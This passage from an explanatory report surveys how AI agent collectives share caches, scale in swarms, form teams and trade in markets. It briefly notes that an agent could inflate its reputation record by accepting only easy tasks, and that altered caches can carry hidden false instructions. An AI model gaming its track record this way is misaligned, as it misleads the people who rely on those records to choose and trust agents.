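where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units that store keys and values) in each layer, d the length of each key or value, b the number of bytes per number, and T the number of tokens. The factor of 2 covers keys and values. A model with 32 layers, 8 heads, lists of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number needs about 131 kilobytes per token. For 10,000 tokens that comes to the 1.3 gigabytes in the table.

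*Agent Primitives* (2026) explains how one agent can give its cache to another. Software joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions at every layer and renumbers the positions into one sequence. The receiver then writes as though it had read the sender's context itself. This works only if both agents have the same parameters. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that different models store information differently, so they generally need a way to convert one model's cache for another. Copies of one model can therefore share caches more easily than different models can.

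The clearest benefit so far is speed. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) blended one model's cache into another's without extra training, and the receiver began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Accuracy was up to 8.6 percentage points higher than when the receiver worked alone, but this gain was not measured against the receiver reading a message. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) trained a 13-megabyte converter to send only information that the receiver lacked. In early experiments with agents that had read different material, it was 8.5 times faster than text and increased the number of exactly correct answers by 23%.

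Other results are less encouraging. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which agents communicating through internal states did as well as agents using text, but never better. It also cites an audit by Zhang and Emu, which found that agents can appear to communicate through internal states when little information passes between them.

Text should work well when the agents are copies of the same model, because a copy that receives the full text can compute the same cache itself from the text and its parameters. Passing the cache saves that computation and preserves details that a summary would drop, but it gives an identical copy no information beyond what is in the full text. An exception would be an agent that did some of its reasoning without writing tokens, because its internal state could hold conclusions that are not in the text.

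Caches are large, but *KVMARK* (2026) cites a method that reduces this problem by keeping only 10–20% of the positions. People cannot read a cache as they can a message, so false claims and improper instructions are harder to notice. *KVMARK* addresses the danger that someone might alter a cache in transit between agents, and it cites research on preventing recipients from reconstructing private information from a cache. These methods remain experimental, and deployed systems still use text.

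### Merging what copies learn into their parameters

All the channels so far leave the receiving model's parameters unchanged, so what the agent learns disappears when its context is cleared unless someone has saved it. Training can make the lesson permanent. Each copy works through different examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would affect its errors. If θ stands for the current parameters, gᵢ for the gradient from copy i, and η for the size of the adjustment, then N copies can pool their experience by computing

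θ_new = θ − η × (g₁ + … + g_N)/N.

Every copy then loads the new parameters, so the lesson takes up no space in a context window and no copy has to put it into words. Genewein and colleagues consider this an advantage of digital minds that people cannot match.

Developers already train one model on many processors at once by averaging gradients, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. An agent's discoveries can then enter the parameters of other copies only if the developer collects a record of them and trains a new version on it. Genewein and colleagues compare this process with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which searched for better moves than its network would have chosen alone and then trained the network on what it found.

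Averaging weakens rare discoveries, since a lesson that only one of 1,000 copies has learned enters the average at a thousandth of its original strength. *Model Swarms* instead has several specialised models repeatedly adjust their parameters towards the best versions found so far, and it can work with as few as 200 examples. With either method, a false lesson is harder to remove than a false file, because no one can identify the parameters that contain it.

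Changing parameters can also transfer tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow. Organisations pass on such skills through apprenticeship, which is slow. When one copy of a model has learned such a skill, the skill is stored in its parameters, so a developer can transfer it to every other copy without describing it.

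### Lawrence's case for a narrow channel

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication has benefits. In *Living Together* (2017), he defines an intelligence's embodiment factor as

embodiment factor = compute power / communication bandwidth.

People have a high embodiment factor because they can think much more than they can say. Genewein and colleagues summarise the argument that this forces people to build detailed models of the world and of one another, and to develop abstractions that convey a lot in a few words. A doctor with one minute to hand over a patient has to work out what is wrong, whereas a machine could send every measurement. Machines that can exchange nearly everything may never need such abstractions, and so may not learn to form them.

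Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, offer some indirect support for Lawrence's claim. They simulated codes with a limit on predictive information, which is how much the earlier part of a message reveals about the later part. The codes with the lowest predictive information divided messages into separate meaningful pieces resembling words and phrases. Real languages also had lower predictive information than artificial alternatives. This limit applies to processing a sequence, not to the number of bits per second between speakers, so the study supports the general idea that constraints produce useful structure more than it supports Lawrence's specific claim.

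Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to understand and use human abstractions, but the group is unsure whether this is enough. A collective could inherit the concepts of existing science from its training and still be poor at inventing new ones. Its operator could respond by narrowing the channel between teams, whereas people cannot choose to widen the channel between themselves. For example, the operator could allow each team only a one-page report to the others while keeping the full records available for checking. None of these experiments tested whether a page limit would lead agents to form new concepts or only to write shorter summaries.

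## Running many attempts and experiments at once

A collective can gain from its size even if its members share no information. An operator can give one problem to a thousand copies of a model, let each work alone, and keep any solution they find. Companies seldom pay a thousand people to do the same job expecting to discard 999 of the results, but copies can be cheap enough to make this worthwhile.

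### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. They produce one success on average, but sometimes they produce two or three and sometimes none. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts give only a 1% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, which is 3,000 in the first case and 3 million in the second.

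If k copies of a model work on a problem independently and each has a chance p of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about k × p, as long as that chance is small. Making the model ten times as likely to solve the problem then raises the chance of success about as much as running ten times as many copies. If p is zero because the agents lack an idea that the solution needs, extra copies don't help.

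Average test scores can hide progress on hard problems. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems in a test and a one-in-a-million chance of solving each of the rest. The average score is 5% with one attempt at each problem, 33% with ten, 50% with 100 and 50.5% with 10,000. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises the chance of solving any given hard problem a hundredfold, but the average barely changes, so the extra agents seem to have stopped helping.

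Running many attempts works much better when a solution can be checked in stages. Suppose a proof needs three ideas in a row and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each one on each attempt. If the agents share nothing, an attempt at the full proof has a one in a million chance (0.01³) of succeeding, so the collective needs about a million attempts on average. But if a proof checker can confirm the first idea before anyone looks for the second, the collective can give every agent the confirmed result and start the next search from there. Each stage then takes about 100 attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about 300.

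Running many attempts at once helps only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer and the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so a thousand copies may be worth far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Repeated attempts suit problems that one agent could finish alone with enough luck. Large projects also contain different tasks that agents can divide among themselves, and the gain then depends on how many of those tasks can happen at the same time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction f of a job can be split among N workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the job finishes faster by a factor of

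1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

If 95% of the work can be split among agents, 100 agents finish about 17 times faster than one, and 10,000 agents about 20 times faster. The remaining 5% takes the same time however many agents there are, so the speedup can never exceed 20 times. The DeepMind standard for superintelligence may require a collective to finish ten times faster, which is impossible if more than a tenth of the work is sequential.

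Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. A team reviewing research on a drug might use extra agents to read ten times as many papers, while the sequential part, such as agreeing on the question and writing the conclusion, took about as long as before. The gain, measured by the amount of work done, would keep growing with N, but the review would not be finished any sooner.

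Real projects have more complicated dependencies than a job with one sequential part and one divisible part. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) represents a task as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from each step to the later steps that depend on it and never form a loop. An agent can start a step only when all the steps it depends on are finished. A collective working in parallel on one task is usually called a swarm. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on a waiting step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps it can do.

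Two quantities determine how fast such a project can go. If W is the time that all the steps would take one agent, and S is the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, then N agents need at least

max(W/N, S).

Chai's simulated tasks resemble a search for a better recipe for training an AI model. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step takes 1 unit of time in the top layer and 10 in the bottom one. The whole task contains roughly 3,000 units of work, and a chain of steps from top to bottom takes about 94, so no number of agents could finish everything much more than 30 times faster than one agent.

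Chai scores each run in two ways. Coverage is the share of steps completed, which suits jobs like checking every file in a program. The best score is the value of the best recipe found so far, which matters more in research. In the simulation, each new recipe changes an earlier one. About five in six changes are improvements near the top of the graph, but only about one in three is in the deepest layer. In a graph of this size, the best recipe typically lies 94% of the way down, and the chain leading to it takes about 84 units. Extra agents can explore dead ends while others follow that chain, but they cannot shorten it.

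A collective could also start several separate searches. Chai's simulated searches vary in promise, so some directions turn out better than others. The best recipe in a typical search is worth about 0.83 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and about one search in six contains a recipe worth 0.95. By the repeated-attempts formula, four complete searches have a 52% chance of including one that good, and ten have an 84% chance but require ten times the resources of one search.

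Chai based the shape of these graphs partly on data, fitting the pattern of connections to two real searches, one for a way to train language models and one for a way to train image generators. The simulation is therefore more informative about AI research than about fields such as chemistry, where the chains of dependent steps might be much longer or shorter.

### Stepping on toes

Workers who are free to start at once may still get in one another's way. Economists who study research call this "stepping on toes". Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones, who studied the ages of inventors) put the effect into a model of economic growth in 1995. If other conditions stay the same, N researchers produce new ideas at a rate proportional to

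N^λ.

With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. With λ = 0.5, they produce about 1.4 times as many, and a hundredfold increase in researchers gives only a tenfold increase in ideas.

Duplication alone can produce this pattern. If there are 1,000 equally promising ideas and each researcher independently picks one at random, a hundred researchers would test about 95 different ideas and a thousand would test about 632. Ten thousand would test practically all of them, with about ten people on each. In this example, λ starts close to 1 and falls towards zero as the untested ideas run out. A coordinator who assigned each researcher a different idea would keep λ at 1 until all 1,000 were taken, after which additional researchers would add nothing.

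Nobody has measured λ precisely for human science. In his 1993 work on patents and research spending, Samuel Kortum cites estimates between about 0.1 and 0.6 for the exponent relating the two. These are a rough guide to λ at best, because many discoveries are never patented and patents vary enormously in value. Estimates from individual firms also miss some of the duplication between rivals.

Human λ may be low for reasons that do not apply to copies. A field that expands quickly may have to recruit less able people, whereas every copy of an agent is equally capable. Competing laboratories keep their plans secret, but the owner of a collective can put every agent's plans in a shared file. However, a thousand copies of one model may all consider the same idea the most promising, so they would probably choose less varied ideas than a thousand people with different educations.

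### Ord's comparison of swarms with a single agent

An operator can use extra tokens to add agents or to let one agent work for longer. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also studies the economics of AI, compared these options in a short post, *Swarm Scaling* (2026). Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reports the post's main results in issue 475 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they ran in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord sees speed as the main reason to use a swarm.

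Those figures imply that λ is 0.5, if N agents are worth N^λ times as much as one agent that spends the same number of tokens as each of them. Four agents that each spend half as many tokens as a single agent match it when 4^λ × ½ = 1. Ord finds more broadly that using ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This corresponds to a λ between about 0.48 and 0.70, which overlaps the upper part of the range that Kortum cites for patents and extends a little beyond it.

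If λ stayed the same at every size, a swarm of N agents would reach the single agent's result N^λ times faster and use N^(1 − λ) times as many tokens. The table compares this with Amdahl's law for a job that is 95% divisible.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Extra token cost | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Extra token cost | Speed-up under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 5× | 2× | 6.9× |
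| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4× | 17× |
| 10,000 | 100× | 100× | 631× | 16× | 20× |

The rows for 100 and 10,000 agents are extrapolations, and the row for 10,000 is probably too generous. A power law such as N^λ grows without limit, but no project can finish faster than its longest chain of dependent steps allows, so a curve that fits small swarms must eventually flatten.

The economists' λ and Ord's also measure different things. In growth models, λ describes how many ideas a larger workforce produces, while in Ord's comparison it describes how many tokens one agent would need to match a swarm. If a single agent gains little from extra tokens, the swarm gains even less. For example, if λ = 0.5, a swarm of 100 agents performs like one agent with ten times the tokens. If each tenfold increase in one agent's tokens adds 10 points to its score on a hard test, that swarm gains 10 points. A swarm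 of a million performs like one agent with a thousand times the tokens, so it gains 30.

Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because AI would be less likely to speed up its own development dramatically if swarms of AI researchers were very inefficient. The measured value is high enough that a dramatic speed-up remains possible. Clark is more optimistic about swarms and suggests that better coordination could bring larger returns.

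### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

Comparisons between teams and single agents are misleading when the team uses more computation. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, an early example described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 planned a search and sent out several agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to look for information in parallel. The system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team succeeded, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

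The team also used far more tokens than the lone agent. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, though the lone agent might have had trouble using more tokens well.

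*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Single agents did better than teams when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

The paper explains this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. If the messages are produced from C, they can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. In symbols,

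I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. An agent with the full context could always write the messages itself and then answer from them as the team would, so in principle it can do at least as well.

That result is correct, but the inequality doesn't apply when ten agents search ten different archives, because their messages contain facts that were never in a single agent's context. It also assumes that an agent can make full use of everything it has read, which becomes less plausible as the record grows. In mathematics, the statement of a problem already determines its answer, so a solver has all the information at the start. The inequality does not measure the computation the solver still needs to reach that answer.

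Groups of AI agents can make poor decisions when information is divided among them. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes Anthropic's version of the "hidden profile" experiment, which psychologists use to study human groups. Four agents had to agree on a decision. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. For most families of models, the groups picked the right option after discussion only between 17% and 36% of the time. A lone agent that had all the evidence almost always picked it. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached about 85%, and Azhar and Warren say nobody knows why. The weakness is therefore not inherent in teams, although even the best team did no better than a single agent with all the evidence.

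Other comparisons favour teams when the work has many separate parts. Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, summarises a study in which teams did 80.8% better than single agents on some tasks and 70% worse on others. Teams became much less likely to help once a single agent could score above about 45% alone. Huxiu concludes that success depends on the number of independent and useful lines of exploration rather than the number of agents.

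Dividing a long job among several agents can even reduce the number of tokens processed. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* discusses tasks such as checking every file in a program, where a single agent keeps re-reading a growing record. Suppose there are 1,000 files of 2,000 tokens each, and the agent re-reads all the earlier files whenever it opens a new one. It would process about a billion tokens in total, while twenty agents with 50 files each would process about 51 million. Saving the model's key-value cache reduces the computation needed for re-reading but doesn't eliminate it, and few context windows could hold all the files. The design comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which reported that parallel agents cut the time its Kimi K2.5 model took to finish by a factor of 4.5. Doubleword has a commercial interest in the method because it runs models for customers, but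 this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Kilo, which makes coding agents, says that swarms running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved hard problems better than single agents did, at a lower total cost, because agents stopped duplicating work and quit once one of them had the answer. The company gives no figures, and the claim conflicts with Ord's finding that swarms use more tokens.

Both could be right about different tasks. Suppose an attempt at a problem is equally likely to take one hour or, if the agent pursues a bad idea, 100 hours. One agent needs 50.5 hours on average. If four agents start together and all stop when the first one finishes, they use an average of about 29 agent-hours in total, because at least one usually finishes in an hour. But a single agent that abandoned any attempt still unfinished after an hour and started again would need only two hours on average. The four agents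 use fewer agent-hours because they don't persist with a bad idea, and a well-managed single agent can do that too.

### Naam on speed and harder problems

The futurist Ramez Naam has made the most detailed case against expecting too much from large swarms, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He accepts that more agents solve many problems sooner, but argues that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Models of an intelligence explosion usually assume far larger gains than experiments have found. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents become much better at dividing them up.

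Ord's measurements support the claim about speed, since the swarm used extra tokens to save time. The equal-budget comparison also fits, because splitting a fixed amount of thinking among several agents did not improve their reasoning. Ord and Naam draw different lessons about an intelligence explosion, but their data need not conflict. A swarm can perform as well as one agent given many times more tokens and still gain only a few points on a hard test, if extra tokens bring only small gains.

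The evidence that gains stop altogether is harder to interpret. As the two-group example showed, a test score can level off while the chance of solving each hard problem continues to rise in proportion to the number of agents. Someone would need to estimate p for individual problems to tell whether extra agents had stopped helping. Naam also extends the experimental curves to a billion agents, far more than anyone has tested, and acknowledges that there is less data than one would like.

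Speed and the ability to solve harder problems are also less separate than the argument suggests. Ten thousand agents working for a week do about 192 agent-years of work. One agent could in theory do the same work, but it would take far too long to meet any practical deadline, and its record would outgrow any context window long before it finished. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to find its Navier–Stokes solution. That success does not show how many agents were needed, but a single agent would hardly have been a practical alternative.

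Naam's objection is stronger for problems that require one unlikely idea and show no sign of progress until someone has it. The repeated-attempts formula then applies to the whole problem, so if each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a million agents making one attempt each have a 0.1% chance of solving it. The objection is much weaker when a verifier can confirm partial results, because sharing those results turns one nearly impossible search into several feasible ones. How many important problems can be divided this way is an empirical question, and Naam suggests that for machine learning the answer may depend on the structure of the problems.

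Better models would also improve the odds. If a new model raises p from one in a billion to one in a million, the same million agents have a 63% chance of at least one success. Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished the essay, doubts that limits on swarms matter much while models are improving so steadily.

### Experiments that queue for equipment

Much of science needs measurements as well as time to think, and adding agents doesn't shorten the wait for an instrument. If a laboratory has m instruments and each experiment occupies one of them for h days, it can complete at most m/h experiments a day, however many agents propose them.

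In a paper quoted by Clark, Google DeepMind researchers predict that the main constraints on AI scientists will be "physical resources and empirical validation", rather than a shortage of promising ideas. They propose a market in which agents put forward experiments and compete for scarce equipment.

Extra thought can still make each experiment more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 50 instruments and each experiment occupies one of them for two days, so it can run 25 experiments a day. Its agents propose 10,000 ideas a day, of which 1% are good. If the laboratory picks ideas at random, it finds one good idea every four days. If the agents first screen the ideas, rejecting 95% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, about 585 remain, of which 90 are good. The laboratory then finds nearly four good ideas a day, so screening makes the same equipment about 15 times as productive. Proposing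 another 10,000 ideas of the same quality would add almost nothing, because the instruments are already occupied with ideas that passed.

This limit also applies to AI research, even though its experiments run on computers. Training even a small test model takes compute, which the agents designing the experiments also need. According to Naam, OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments had depended on tokens alone, that would imply an exponent of about 0.1, far lower than Ord's λ. The comparison is crude, since some of the tokens were used for other work and the experiments may have become larger or better chosen. Still, it suggests that a large increase in AI activity can lead to a much smaller increase in the number of experiments.

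Agents can also run some of the equipment. C5R Corp's SciUniverse tests models on 92 tasks in a largely automated laboratory, including preparing samples, controlling instruments and adapting procedures. Clark reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3% of them at an average cost of about $41 per task, while the next best passed 32.5%. Agents that can operate a laboratory could keep it running all night, but a collective would still have to build or rent many more instruments to run ten times as many experiments.

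Some experiments cannot go faster, whatever resources are available. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, and a training run takes weeks even on a great many processors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of AI improving itself have neglected this kind of delay. Ord defines the generation time as the time needed to go once round the loop from better AI to better AI research and back. AI capabilities could still grow faster than exponentially if the generation time stayed long. But they could not grow without limit by a fixed date, as some models predict, unless the generation time rapidly approached zero. If every round includes a month-long training run, adding agents cannot bring the generation time below a month.

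## Forming, directing and dissolving teams

In most current systems, a coordinator agent splits up a large task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. It can assemble a team in seconds and shut it down the same afternoon. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* that OpenAI began selling such teams on 29 September 2026.

### The life of a temporary team

Suppose an online shop finds that some card payments are failing and gives the problem to a coordinator. The coordinator first works out which tasks can be done at the same time. One agent can read the payment logs while another looks through recent code changes, but the team can't write a fix until it knows the cause.

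*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that a coordinator keep splitting a task until it can check the result of every part. For example, the coordinator could narrow "make payments reliable", which is too vague to check, to "make these 200 failed payments succeed on a test system". The rule is harder to follow in open-ended research, where people often cannot say in advance what a good result would look like.

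The coordinator then creates the members. In the kind of team that *SwarmBench* (2026) describes, it gives each member a role, a model to run on, a set of tools, and the context or instructions for its part of the work. The agent reading logs might run on a cheap model and the one writing the repair on an expensive one. Choosing the context is the difficult part. Tomašev and colleagues point out that experienced people often give juniors incomplete instructions because they overestimate what the juniors know, and a capable coordinator can make the same mistake.

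Each member also needs permissions. The log reader might get read-only access to payment records with the card numbers removed, while the repairer can edit a copy of the shop's software but not the live version. An agent that delegates part of its work should pass on only the permissions that part requires. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that name the agent, what it may do, and when its rights begin and end. The rights then expire automatically, and the owner can revoke them early if the agent misbehaves.

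While the team works, the coordinator can ask for progress reports or watch for changes in the shared files. If the log reader stops responding, the coordinator replaces it. Its response to a more serious failure should depend on whether the damage is reversible. It can reassign a faulty draft automatically, but Tomašev and colleagues recommend that it stop or consult a person before an important and irreversible step, such as refunding thousands of customers.

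At the end, the coordinator runs the 200 payments again, combines the findings into a report and saves any notes worth keeping. It then cancels the permissions and halts the agents.

### What happens to the costs of hiring

Human organisations take much longer to form teams. An employer has to advertise a post, interview candidates and wait for the successful one to leave another job. Contractors can start sooner, but someone has to find them and agree terms. A manager who forms a project team from existing staff must persuade other departments to release them. Research consortia are slower still. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, usually requires at least three organisations from three countries, and it allows eight months from the proposal deadline to the signing of a grant agreement.

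A coordinator that creates its own team members does not need to search for candidates, wait out notice periods or manage careers. People want training, promotion and a job to go to when the project ends, so they may avoid useful work that would not help them get these. An agent can do that work, however dull, and stop when it is finished.

Contractors have a reason to do good work because bad work may make it harder to find more. That incentive is missing for an agent that will soon be shut down, so any reputation has to belong to the model or the company that runs it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping permanent records of completed tasks, though they note that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy ones.

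However fast agents work, a manager still has to specify the task and judge the result. Suppose a manager spends two hours explaining a job, a human team spends 40 hours doing it, and the manager spends three hours checking it. If agents do the same work in ten minutes, that stage is 240 times faster, but the whole job is only about nine times faster. For small tasks, delegating can take more effort than the work is worth, in which case an agent should do the job itself.

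Some of the difficulties of a consortium also return when the agents have different owners. Two companies still have to agree on who may see their data and who will own the results, even if their agents can draft the agreement in a minute.

### One coordinator and its workers

A single coordinator with a group of workers suits tasks that divide into parts with clear outputs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a well-defined request and receiving a well-defined response. Most of a coordinator's work consists of such exchanges.

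The arrangement depends heavily on one agent, the coordinator. If it plans badly, the whole team's work is wasted, and every result has to pass through its context window. Tomašev and colleagues compare this limit with a manager's span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise effectively. Human organisations get round the limit by adding layers of managers.

### Garicano's hierarchy and the AI chief executive

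*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, gave a different reason for layers of management. Workers meet many common problems and a few rare ones. Teaching everyone to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass anything harder to a manager, who may pass it up again. People at the top spend their time only on problems nobody below could solve.

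Suppose workers solve a share q of their problems themselves, and each question takes a manager a fraction h of the time a worker has for one problem. One manager can then support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − q))

workers. If workers solve 80% of problems and a question takes a tenth of the time, a manager can support 50 workers. If the manager deals with questions ten times faster, the number rises to 500.

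In Garicano's model, easier communication leads workers to learn less, because they can ask for help instead, while easier learning leads them to solve more problems alone. AI makes both easier, especially learning, because what one system has learned can be copied to others. If every worker is a copy of the manager, each worker already knows whatever the manager learned in training, so passing a problem up achieves little.

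Layers become useful again when the best model is expensive to run. Say a small model costs $1 per problem and solves 80% of them, while a large model costs $10 and solves them all. Trying the small model first and sending its failures to the large one costs an average of $3 per problem. However, Garicano's workers know when they can't solve a problem, and current models are often overconfident, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Without a reliable way to detect the small model's failures, many of its wrong answers would never reach the large one.

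Genewein and colleagues think there is another reason AI could remove layers of management. Human hierarchies are deep partly because people can exchange so little information, whereas an AI chief executive "may in some quite literal sense be able to 'talk' to every employee". Increasing each manager's subordinates from ten to a hundred would cut the management needed for 10,000 workers from four layers and 1,111 managers to two layers and 101 managers.

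Reducing management to one manager would be much harder. A 500-token report from each of 10,000 workers comes to 5 million tokens, or about 37 books. The operator could start a hundred copies of the chief executive and give each one a hundred reports, but the copies would then have to compare what they had read, which amounts to a layer of middle management. They would at least share the chief executive's priorities and judgement, which human middle managers often don't.

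Every extra layer also makes a misunderstanding more likely to spread. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current models will comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule. If a coordinator slightly misreads a request, the agents below it may carry out the wrong task perfectly. The paper therefore argues that agents should question ambiguous instructions, even though this slows them down.

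### Peers and common work lists

A flat group of peers has no coordinator, so its members discuss the problem and decide among themselves who does what, like a few scientists writing a paper together. This makes sense when nobody yet knows how to divide the problem, or when the main need is for criticism. Current agents struggle most with this arrangement. Anthropic found that they stumble when they have to treat one another as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

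Agents that share a work list hardly need to talk to each other. Someone writes the tasks, and any free agent claims one, completes it and returns for another. Customer-support departments and open-source software projects already work this way. If an agent crashes, software can put its task back on the list after a time limit, and the operator can add a thousand agents without changing the plan.

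Work lists suit many similar, independent tasks, such as translating 10,000 product descriptions. They are much worse for designing an aircraft, because completing every item does not guarantee that the parts fit together. Agents that choose their own tasks may also leave the hardest until last, so the list may need priorities.

### Economy of Minds

Markets coordinate people without a central plan. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy, but that prices let people act on it anyway. Computer scientists had applied this idea to software by 1993, when *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* treated programs as producers and consumers in an artificial economy. Under the right conditions, such an economy can coordinate programs with very little communication.

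In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market of this kind from language-model agents. All the agents in a market run on the same unchanging model. Each agent has a prompt for deciding whether to act in the current situation, a prompt for choosing what to do, a fixed bid and some virtual money.

At each step of a task, every agent looks at the situation and decides whether it is eligible to act. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins and takes one action. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward that the action earns. If b is the winner's bid and r the reward, then

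winner's money changes by r − b, and the previous agent's money rises by b.

Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor bids 4 and a verifier bids 5, and they act in that order. Each pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, except the planner, which acts first and pays the system. If the final answer is correct, the verifier receives a reward of 10. The planner and the executor then each gain 1, and the verifier gains 5. The earlier agents therefore profit from steps that led to success, although only the verifier receives the reward.

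If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 5 while the other two still profit, even if the planner caused the mistake. The planner is worse off only later, once the agents that pay to continue its bad plans have run out of money.

Between tasks, every agent pays rent, and the system removes any agent whose balance is below zero. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system rewrites the prompts of bankrupt agents to correct their failures. The first time a new agent is eligible, the system sets its bid just above the highest competing bid, so it always gets at least one chance. The bid then stays fixed and, unlike a bid in an ordinary auction, does not reflect what the agent expects to earn from the current job.

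Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. In most of them, each agent was limited in some way, such as to short answers or a single tool, while the agents it competed with had no such limits.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (Llama 3.1 8B) | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for a single agent |
| Questions about company finances | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% for a single agent |
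| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, for another self-improving system |
| Chip design (energy × time; lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a single agent |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for an evolutionary coding agent |

Qi and colleagues emphasise the rise from 15.9% to 57.0% in mathematics. The 57.0% beats the single agent, but it comes from the best run, and the average run did worse than the single agent. The finance result is better evidence because the average run also beat the single agent.

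The finance experiment also suggests which parts of the economy matter. Without auctions, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, still above the single agent. It fell to 33.5% when rich agents could no longer produce new versions, and to 26.0% when the system stopped replacing failed agents with corrected ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from repeatedly testing and rewriting prompts, which a central manager could also do.

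In another test, the researchers added a generalist that could use all the financial tools. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to one, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The specialists had developed precise rules for when to act, while the generalist had collected a long list of vague ones.

These economies were tiny, with 10 to 17 agents, according to John (2026) in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*. John reports that Qi wants to compare a market with a stronger model or a longer-thinking one on the same computing budget. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell whether any improvement comes from the market or from the extra computation. The system also needs a reward for every task during training, so somebody must still be able to judge the result.

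### Buying and selling between owners

Markets have a stronger advantage when agents belong to different organisations, because no coordinator can give orders to all of them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine research agents paying one another for the use of scientific instruments, simulators and private data. A university's agent could buy an hour on another laboratory's microscope without waiting for a grant or a formal partnership. A robot that was far from a job could pay a closer one to do it, even if the closer one was busy.

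*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how one agent might hire another. The buyer advertises a task, other agents bid, and the winner accepts a contract that sets out how the buyer will check the work, the penalty for failure and the compensation if the buyer cancels. If the winner gives up, it may have to pay any extra cost of hiring a replacement. If it subcontracts part of the work, it sends the buyer signed reports on the subcontractor, and the buyer checks whether the winner is supervising properly.

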